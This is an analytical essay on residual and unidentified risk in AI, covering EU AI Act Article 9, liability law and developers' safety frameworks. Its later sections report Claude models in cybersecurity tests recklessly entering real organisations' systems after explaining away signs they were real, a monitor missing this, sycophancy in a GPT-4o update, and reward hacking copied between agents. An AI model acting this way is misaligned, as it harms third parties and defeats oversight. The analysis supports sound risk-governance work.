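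It makes more sense to apply paragraph 3 to each risk as a whole than to each part of a risk. The provider then asks whether design or information could reduce the risk at all and, if so, has to judge what is left. If paragraph 3 excluded the part of a risk that nobody can reasonably remove, the provider would have almost no residual risk to judge, because residual risk is often that part. Even if paragraph 3 applies to whole risks, a severe risk that nobody can reasonably reduce seems to fall outside Article 9, although it may be the best reason not to sell the system.

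### Does the overall judgement include unidentified risk?

Paragraph 5 requires measures that leave both the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the system's "overall residual risk" at a level "judged to be acceptable". For the recruitment system, the first requirement covers listed hazards, such as a bias against women learned from past hiring decisions. It is unclear whether the second covers risks missing from the list.

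Several details suggest that it doesn't. The measures in paragraph 5 are those that paragraph 2 requires against "the risks identified", and paragraph 5 also calls for the reduction of risks "identified and evaluated". The limit to reasonably foreseeable risks would mean little if the overall judgement included all the others. Even after a thorough search, a provider can't judge a particular risk it hasn't found. Authorities will be able to fine providers for breaches, and it would be harsh to fine one for missing something that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

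But "overall residual risk" has no such qualifier. The legislators wrote "identified" elsewhere in the article and "relevant" in the phrase about each hazard, so they could have limited the overall risk in the same way. The Act's definition of risk doesn't require anyone to know about the risk either. Paragraph 2 also provides for "other risks possibly arising" after sale, so it would be odd to treat the original list as complete.

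Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance. Providers can count failures in these tests without knowing what caused them. If the recruitment system ranks 3% of strong candidates near the bottom and the listed hazards explain only a third of these cases, the provider has evidence of an unlisted risk. An overall judgement that ignored the remaining cases would be hard to defend.

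The most convincing reading is in between. A provider doesn't have to describe or treat a risk that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, but when it judges the system as a whole, it has to consider signs that its list of risks is incomplete. This reading gives "overall" a meaning beyond the sum of the listed risks without requiring the impossible. No court has yet decided the point.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

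The Act requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice it will usually be the provider. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that self-certification is the default under the Act, though some products need approval from an independent body. Authorities can investigate later, but by then the system is already in use.

The provider earns money from the recruitment system, while the applicants bear most of the risk. In the Kalkar case, the German parliament had decided to accept nuclear power, but no public body has to approve the provider's judgement before most systems go on sale. The European Parliament wanted providers to involve experts and external stakeholders "when relevant", but the final Article 9 doesn't include that provision. A provider can still consult disabled people's organisations about its recruitment system, and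 might well discover the problem with screen readers that way.

### How new risks get onto the list after sale

Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They have to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. Article 9 then requires the provider to use the data to evaluate risks it may have missed.

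Pooling the data makes rare faults much easier to detect. Suppose one applicant in 500 uses a CV formatted for a screen reader. With 300 applicants a year, the shop would see such a CV about once every 20 months and would probably never notice a pattern. If the developer has 1,000 customers of the same size, its system handles about 600 such CVs a year. The developer can detect the fault if its customers send it enough data, but applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and few will complain.

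The provider evaluates the new risk under point (c) of paragraph 2, but point (d) requires measures only against risks identified under point (a). This small gap in the drafting gives a provider a weak argument that it must evaluate the fault but need not fix it. The argument is weak because the process is continuous. Once the provider has found the fault, the risk is "known" and belongs under point (a) in the next round.

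Monitoring therefore brings unidentified risks under Article 9 once they have begun to harm people. Until then, the law relies on the provider to find them through its search and tests.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 was stricter on paper. The final text made these changes:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final text |
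|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Known and "reasonably" foreseeable |
| Limit on which risks count | None of this kind | Only risks that design or information can reasonably address |
| Residual risk of each hazard | "Any" residual risk | The "relevant" residual risk |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" |
| Telling users | Provider communicates "those residual risks" | No such sentence in Article 9; it refers to the Act's general rules on information |

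The last change affects the question of unidentified risk. A provider can't communicate a risk it doesn't know about, so the sentence in the proposal suggested that "residual risks" meant only known ones. Without that sentence, there is one less argument for reading the term that narrowly.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that "as far as possible" was unworkable, mainly because of experience with medical devices. EU law on devices uses the same phrase but specifies that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance between benefit and risk, a clarification the AI proposal left out. The Commission had also insisted on a strict reading for devices, objecting in 2010 to parts of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for devices, that let manufacturers consider cost. ISO later clarified that in Europe there was no "room for economic considerations".

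The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Manufacturers still weighed costs but had a reason to hide it, and some consultants advised them to put the economic analysis in a separate document.

The proposal would have caused the same problem for AI, since a provider can always add one more test or filter. It required providers to take account of the "state of the art", but this can mean whatever the industry already does. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept so that OpenAI wouldn't outcompete it. If leading companies lower their standards to keep up with each other, a rule based on industry practice becomes weaker too.

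They preferred a test of reasonableness, borrowed from the law of negligence. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. For example, lower speed limits save lives, but no country makes everyone drive at five kilometres an hour. They accepted that engineers are badly placed to make these value judgements and that companies tend to give too much weight to their own costs. They therefore proposed giving more weight to safety than to cost, and involving regulators and the people affected.

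#### As low as reasonably practicable

Their suggested compromise was ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the burden of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Some regulators and engineers allow a larger disproportion for more serious risks.

Suppose a fault in an AI system causes expected harm valued at €100,000 a year, and a measure costing €250,000 a year would remove it. An ordinary cost-benefit test wouldn't require the measure. ALARP would require it if "grossly disproportionate" meant, say, costing more than three times the benefit. The strict reading of "as far as possible" would require it even if it cost €50 million a year.

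*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* applies the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard to the final text of the Act. It classes the practices that the Act bans as intolerable risks, and high-risk systems as risks that are tolerable only once they have been made as low as reasonably practicable. The standard becomes stricter as techniques for reducing risk improve. For example, if researchers invent a better way to remove bias from recruitment systems, a level of bias that used to be acceptable may become unacceptable.

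This is a sensible way to apply Article 9, but the text doesn't settle whether it is correct. In its favour, the article calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance", and paragraph 3 uses the word "reasonably". Against it, "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost, and a measure can be technically feasible but ruinously expensive. The European Parliament proposed the words "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text omits "reasonably". A court could conclude that the legislators rejected the test or that they thought it too obvious to state.

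A provider can't use ALARP to decide how much to spend on a measure against a risk it hasn't imagined, because nobody can estimate the benefit. But ALARP can help the provider decide whether to keep searching for risks. Another round of tests is probably worth its cost if the last round still found new kinds of failure. If several rounds by different teams found none, the provider has a better case for stopping.

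Fundamental rights are harder to fit into this calculation. People have no agreed way to price the harm of ranking a blind applicant too low because of her disability, and discrimination may be unlawful even if preventing it costs more than the harm appears to be worth. ALARP is most useful for injuries and other harms that people can roughly compare with money.

### The position in late 2026

Article 9 doesn't apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have applied to the first group of systems.

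According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, a delay of 16 months. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, a delay of 12 months. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

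The regulation did not change the wording of Article 9, but the Commission can limit Article 9 and related requirements where existing product law gives equal or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects. Medical device manufacturers might then rely more on the device rules, which have their own requirements for residual risk.

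#### The draft standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026; prEN 18228), to help providers comply. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November 2026. CEN's Lithuanian project page, *DI rizikos valdymas* (2026), lists a formal vote as a later stage. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, about eight months before Article 9 first applies.

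The draft defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk control measures have been implemented". It takes this definition from Guide 51 and has no note like ISO's on unidentified risk. It adds interference with fundamental rights to the definition of harm, so unfair treatment of blind applicants counts as harm even if nobody is injured.

In its process, the provider first determines the hazards, then evaluates their risks, controls those risks and monitors the controls. A separate clause covers the overall residual risk. A provider may not put the system on the market if this overall risk is unacceptable, according to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the German engineering association VDE. But, as with other safety standards, a provider that begins with a list of hazards can easily end up judging only the risk that remains from the hazards on that list.

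The standard won't set a limit on residual risk either. *AI Risk Management* requires providers to establish "objective criteria" for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines acceptable risk by the "current values of society", so each provider will have to decide what society accepts. Two companies could follow the same standard, sell similar recruitment systems and accept very different rates of wrongful rejection.

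Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to decide such questions, since people from industry dominate them and civil society organisations struggle to take part. How these bodies work is still disputed. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission for more transparency around the development of AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

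### Safety margins for the most capable models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable ones have to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. They can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

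Developers who sign the Code's chapter on safety and security must write acceptance criteria for each systemic risk they identify. These are usually measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the developer defines the next level of danger before a model reaches it. The developer must justify the tiers and explain how it will use them to judge each identified risk and the overall systemic risk. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds these risks acceptable.

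It also has to include a safety margin, which has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because users find ways to get more out of the model after release.
- The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because the testers didn't bring out the model's full abilities or because similar assessments have proved inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail or attackers may get around them.

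In an invented example, a model enters a dangerous tier when beginners using it can complete 50% of the steps in a hazardous laboratory procedure. Testers measure 40%, but after earlier releases, better prompting raised results on similar tests by up to 15 percentage points. With a 15-point margin, the developer has to treat the model as if it had scored 55% and apply the safeguards for the dangerous tier.

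The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. A developer could add one point or 20, though it would have to justify the margin either way. NASA's guidance, by contrast, suggests multiples of the known risk for different kinds of project.

Most of this margin is for listed risks with uncertain estimates, because a developer can add 15 points to a test of laboratory skills but not to a test nobody has thought of. The margin could cover some unidentified risk if the developer, when judging the accuracy of its past assessments, counts the dangers they missed as well as those they underestimated. The Code also requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it always includes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

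The Code is more specific than Article 9 about responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer has to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. A company can easily assign an owner to a listed risk. To cover unlisted risks, it could make somebody responsible for looking for them and give that person the time and access to do it.

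### Who pays for a defect that nobody could have found?

None of these rules compensates a person harmed by an AI system. The main EU law on compensation is the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which is due to replace a 1985 directive on 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

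Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This is much narrower than ISO's idea of unidentified risk, because the manufacturer's own ignorance doesn't matter. The standard is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible anywhere. In a 1997 case about the older directive at the EU's Court of Justice, the Advocate General gave an example of knowledge that wasn't accessible: research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer couldn't fairly be expected to know about.

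Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives an overdose to patients who take a certain painkiller, because the drug distorts the readings from its sensor. What happens depends on who could have known:

| What people could have known about the defect | Did the manufacturer fail to identify a risk under Article 9? | Who bears the loss under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| It was reasonably foreseeable, but the manufacturer missed it | Yes | The manufacturer |
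| It wasn't reasonably foreseeable, but the most advanced accessible research could have revealed it | No | The manufacturer |
| Nobody could have discovered it | No | The patient, unless national law excludes the defence |

In the second case, the manufacturer has done what Article 9 requires and still has to pay. This gives companies a reason to search harder for risks than the AI Act requires.

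The defence also weakens over time, because the directive takes into account the period when the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer that keeps sending software updates may retain control for years. If researchers publish a study about the painkiller in the pump's second year and a patient is injured in the third, the manufacturer will find it hard to rely on what people knew at the time of sale.

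We don't yet know how courts will apply the defence to AI. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply it to a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The manufacturer couldn't reliably detect such cracks, but the danger of exploding bottles was well known. AI developers likewise know that their models sometimes give dangerous answers for reasons nobody can trace. If courts treat AI the same way, a developer won't escape liability just by showing that nobody could have predicted one particular answer among billions. The defence would cover only kinds of danger that were new to science.

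The directive lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence and, under certain conditions, add new exclusions for particular types of product. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely, and several other countries excluded it for products such as medicines. Two patients with the same pump and the same injury may therefore have different rights in different member states.

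Where the defence succeeds, the patient bears whatever loss health insurance or social security doesn't cover. The usual justification is that companies would otherwise avoid new products, and that insurers can't price a danger nobody has imagined. But the manufacturer can spread the cost more easily than the patient can. If it sells 100,000 pumps and one undiscoverable defect causes €2 million of harm, an extra €20 on the price of each pump would have covered it. Spreading the cost works less well when the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company.

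Some losses fall outside the directive even if the defect was easy to discover. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A customer whose refund goes to a thief has suffered a purely financial loss, so she has to rely on her contract with the shop. A blind applicant whom the recruitment system ranked too low can't claim for discrimination under the directive. She would have to find out that a machine had misread her CV, then sue under her country's discrimination law.

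## What do AI developers say about remaining risk, and what have they missed?

Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable models write their own acceptance criteria. Many do this in a safety framework, a document that explains which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The company then applies the framework in a risk report, which covers all its main models at a given date, or in a system card, which describes the tests and safeguards for one model.

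### Three frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses remaining risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must analyse the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", which is another term for residual risk. Anthropic published its second report under this policy on 14 August 2026.

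OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It has applied the framework in system cards including the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also took part in the pilot exercise for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The exercise covered only misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and only in AI agents that the companies use internally.

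| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks assessed | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Wording of the remaining risk | A rating for each threat, such as "low" | Whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Whether the risk is acceptable |
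| What the company compares it with | Capability thresholds, the benefits of the models and sometimes other developers' risks | Capability thresholds | Capability thresholds |
| Who accepts it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Allowance for unlisted risks | No set amount | No set amount | No set amount |

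OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings can't be compared directly. OpenAI treats GPT-5.4 Thinking as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, which describes what the model could do without safeguards and is therefore closer to a risk before controls. Anthropic's "low" rating for its misalignment risk describes the risk left after controls. The difference between the ratings doesn't mean that OpenAI's model is more dangerous.

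Anthropic's verbal risk ratings are also hard to turn into numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the misalignment risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". One reader might take "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance, another might take it to mean 1 in a million, and both could agree with the report.

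### Who accepts the risk, and compared with what?

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current policy keeps that standard as a recommendation for the whole industry, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet it alone. The company argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of AI development and the world could become less safe.

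This is a reasonable concern, but it allows a company to accept a high risk because other companies' risks are high too. Suppose five developers each add a 1% chance of the same catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that if it stopped, the other four would still pose a risk of almost 4%. If all five continue for that reason, the total risk is about 4.9%.

The policy has some protection against this. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is relatively small. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

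At OpenAI, a committee of board members can delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that wants stronger nonprofit control of the company, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. The group adds that the public knows little about when or why. This power is a real check, but at all three companies the people who decide to accept the risk work for the company or sit on its governing bodies, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

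### Is anything set aside for unlisted risks?

Anthropic's February 2026 report covers what Anthropic calls "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The policy asks for an assessment of overall risk, which could include a margin for threats that nobody has listed. But the decision that follows is whether benefits justify "the identified risks", and outside reviewers must judge whether the report has enough information about those risks. An unlisted threat therefore has no obvious place in either judgement.

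The policy also requires Anthropic to publish its criteria for choosing threats. This helps because outsiders can criticise the list of threats only if they know how the company chose them.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has five "research categories", such as a model's ability to replicate itself or to hide what it can do. OpenAI thinks these could lead to severe harm, but they don't yet meet its conditions for full tracking. Keeping such a list is sensible, but it covers only risks that have already been identified. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, so that testers are warned before a model becomes dangerous. Those thresholds allow for error in the estimate of a listed risk, but they don't help detect a capability that nobody is testing.

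Even without a numerical allowance like NASA's, a developer could write down how much of its overall rating is for threats outside the list.

### A control that was off for eleven months

Anthropic's August report also includes an example of a failed control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

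Anthropic had listed both the danger and the filter, but it didn't know that the filter wasn't running there. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, explains that Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, although the new rating is no worse than "low". By Anthropic's own later judgement, the rating it published in February was too favourable, and a reader of the February report could not have found the error by checking its reasoning.

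The same summary says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence. Models now score so well on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks that the tests can no longer show the limits of what the models can do.

### What outside evaluators may check and publish

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, finds risk reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside evaluators can correct some of this. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that the evidence there wasn't enough by itself to justify the "very low" risk rating, but agreed with the rating because of other evidence. The review is more informative than a plain endorsement because it assesses the conclusion separately from the argument for it.

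Evaluators have often needed a company's permission to publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full reports.

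Anthropic announced new terms later that month. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

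Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where the filter failure belongs.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks:

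- Apollo Research assesses whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training.

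Only Transluce's task is mainly to find what OpenAI's tests leave out. Apollo has four claims to check, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers. Its team may well discover that this risk is larger than OpenAI thought, but would find an unrelated danger only by luck.

Apollo will publish two reports. Under its terms, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

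That last rule matters for unlisted risks because a worried employee may mention a problem long before anyone has documented it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that talking to employees is how outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

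The Anthropic terms are better suited to finding unlisted risks, since people with broad access can follow up on something they didn't expect. But in both arrangements, the company chooses its evaluators.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

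On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published a review of a model update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and in a comparison with the old version, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had no score to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. The review called the release the wrong decision.

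Sycophancy in GPT-4o was an underappreciated risk. OpenAI's staff had discussed it for some time, and the company's public guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it. It was also partly a case of a failed control, because the training signal was weakened. Although a product change caused the risk, it was not "created by treatment", because the thumbs-up signal was there to improve the product, not to treat a risk.

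The comparison with real users couldn't make up for the missing test because it shared a weakness with the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and it will then do well in a trial that measures whether they like it. The expert testers, who used a different kind of judgement, were the ones who noticed something.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the quantitative results were good. The second change is more useful for unlisted risks, because a tester can sense that something is wrong before anyone has a name for it. Four months later, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for sycophancy, among other problems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports Anthropic's finding that both companies'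 models were sycophantic to some degree, even though the risk had already been identified.

### Tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can attack computer systems. The model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. In four cases in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during these tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside company had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

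Neither company knew about the open connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were running without the usual safeguards against misuse so that the evaluations could measure their full ability. Testing them this way is safe only if the environment is sealed, so a single error removed the only barrier.

This looks like a failed control, and in July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had revised that view, finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their task. In the most serious case, researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly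 changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic had already described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards. It concluded that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be, but weren't a new kind of misalignment. This comes close to the definition of an underappreciated risk. An error in one setting exposed the models' behaviour, and the same events moved from one category to another after longer study.

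A separate test supports the later reading. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave one of the same models internet access, so no faulty connection was involved. The model again took unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

One part of this case comes close to an unlisted risk. Anthropic's pre-release tests "did not anticipate" the incidents because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. The open connection, the misleading instructions and the model's habit of explaining away evidence were each fairly ordinary, but nobody had considered them together, just as nobody at the shop had considered a warehouse that replaces parcels alongside an agent that refunds them. Anthropic has since added such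 an exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

When researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation. It also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the worst one, because that reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated, the same mistaken belief that had overcome the model's own caution.

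### Agents that copy each other

The agents in Anthropic's incidents each worked alone. Tests of single agents can mislead a company that runs agents in teams, because one agent may copy another's reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it, for example by altering a program's tests so that they pass.

An invented example shows how much this could affect a risk estimate. Suppose the shop runs 20 refund agents, and tests show that a single agent has a 1% chance per day of cheating by closing cases without checking them. If the agents don't influence each other, an average of 0.2 agents will cheat each day. Now suppose each agent can read the others' finished cases and has a 90% chance of copying a cheat it sees there. There is an 18% chance that at least one agent starts cheating on a given day, and then most of the others follow. The average rises to about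 3.3 agents a day, more than 16 times as many, even though the test of the single agent was accurate.

A developer that had listed reward hacking but measured it only in single agents would have underappreciated the risk. The spread of reward hacking between agents would be an unlisted risk for a developer that had never considered how agents affect each other.

### How much do such cases reveal about the missing risk?

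The missing filter, the GPT-4o update and the cybersecurity incidents all involved a problem that somebody had already named. The Space Shuttle's record was similar, with most of the missing risk in hazards that engineers knew about. These cases are only weak evidence that wholly unlisted risks are rare in AI, because labels such as "recklessness" and "sycophancy" are so broad that almost any new failure will fit under one afterwards. A developer that used a narrower category, such as "recklessness in a test with a real connection and contradictory instructions", would have to call that failure new.

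Some kinds of failure are also more likely to come to light than others. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The cybersecurity incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. It had started looking only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents it found, and neither had noticed anything. A model that gives slightly worse advice to one group of users might never attract attention.

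Anthropic's searches give a rough idea of how many similar incidents could still be hidden. The first covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but missed a set of runs that contained a fourth. The second covered 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. If a search finds each incident with probability r, it finds four out of four with probability r⁴. That is at least 5% whenever r is 0.47 or more, so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents. But if four more incidents had existed, a search with r = 0.47 would have had only an 8% chance of missing all of them, so there may be a few more, but probably not dozens.

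This calculation assumes that hidden incidents are as easy to find as known ones. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that its first filter flagged, and Claude's reasoning had already misled one monitor. The search also covered only signs of internet access, so it couldn't reveal other kinds of harm.

Counts of incidents are hard to compare between companies, because a company that searches hard and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI had 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic hadn't answered a question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised boundaries in the past year. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes in Anthropic's favour that the August report disclosed a good deal that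 the company could have kept quiet.

Harm that developers prevented is also missing from the record, which biases the picture the other way. If OpenAI's testers had stopped the GPT-4o update, there would have been no incident to review. Nobody has counted the dangers that developers prevented, so the three failures could be three out of ten dangers or three out of 1,000. The cases therefore can't supply a multiplier like the ones from rocket flights.

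Developers could better measure the share of incidents their searches miss by planting artificial incidents in their records and counting how many the search finds. If a search found all 60 planted incidents, the 3/n rule would put the share it misses below 5%, with 95% confidence. That estimate would apply only to the kinds of incident that somebody had been able to imagine.

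## When can a mitigated AI system be called safe enough?

A developer that has put its mitigations in place must still decide which of four claims to make about the system. People often confuse these claims with one another. The table lists them for the refund agent, from weakest to strongest, assuming that the shop's managers will tolerate a total cost of $400,000 a year.

| Claim | For the refund agent | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
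|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction claim: the listed risks are smaller than before | Controls have cut the three listed risks from $1,000,000 a year to about $150,000 | Losses before and after the controls | Losses that stay near $1,000,000 |
| Per-risk claim: each listed risk is below its threshold | False claims, overpayments and prompt injection each cost less than $75,000 a year | An estimate for each risk, with its whole likely range under $75,000 | One listed risk above $75,000 |
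| Total-risk claim: all risk together, with an allowance for unidentified risk, is below a threshold | The agent costs the shop less than $400,000 a year, whatever the causes | The sum of the listed risks, an allowance with a stated basis, and checks on actual outcomes | A total above $400,000 |
| Safety claim: the system is safe | The agent poses no intolerable risk to anybody | Evidence on total risk for everyone exposed, and a fair decision about what they should have to tolerate | One intolerable risk to anybody |

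The shop can support the reduction claim and the per-risk claim with its register and some months of monitoring. If human review catches eight false claims in ten instead of nine, the ones it misses cost $100,000 a year. That is still far below the original $500,000, but the per-risk claim no longer holds.

To make the total-risk claim, the managers need an allowance for unlisted causes. Suppose that in the first year of the shop's previous payment system, unlisted causes cost about as much as listed ones. The managers therefore add $150,000, get a total of $300,000 and make the claim. The actual cost is $450,000, so they are wrong, but new evidence can correct them. Discovering the account thefts alone wouldn't disprove the claim, because the thefts cost less than the allowance, but discovering the double payments and the lost profit as well would.

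The safety claim fails because couriers lose work when the agent wrongly blames them, and nobody has asked whether they should have to tolerate that loss, which doesn't appear in the accounts.

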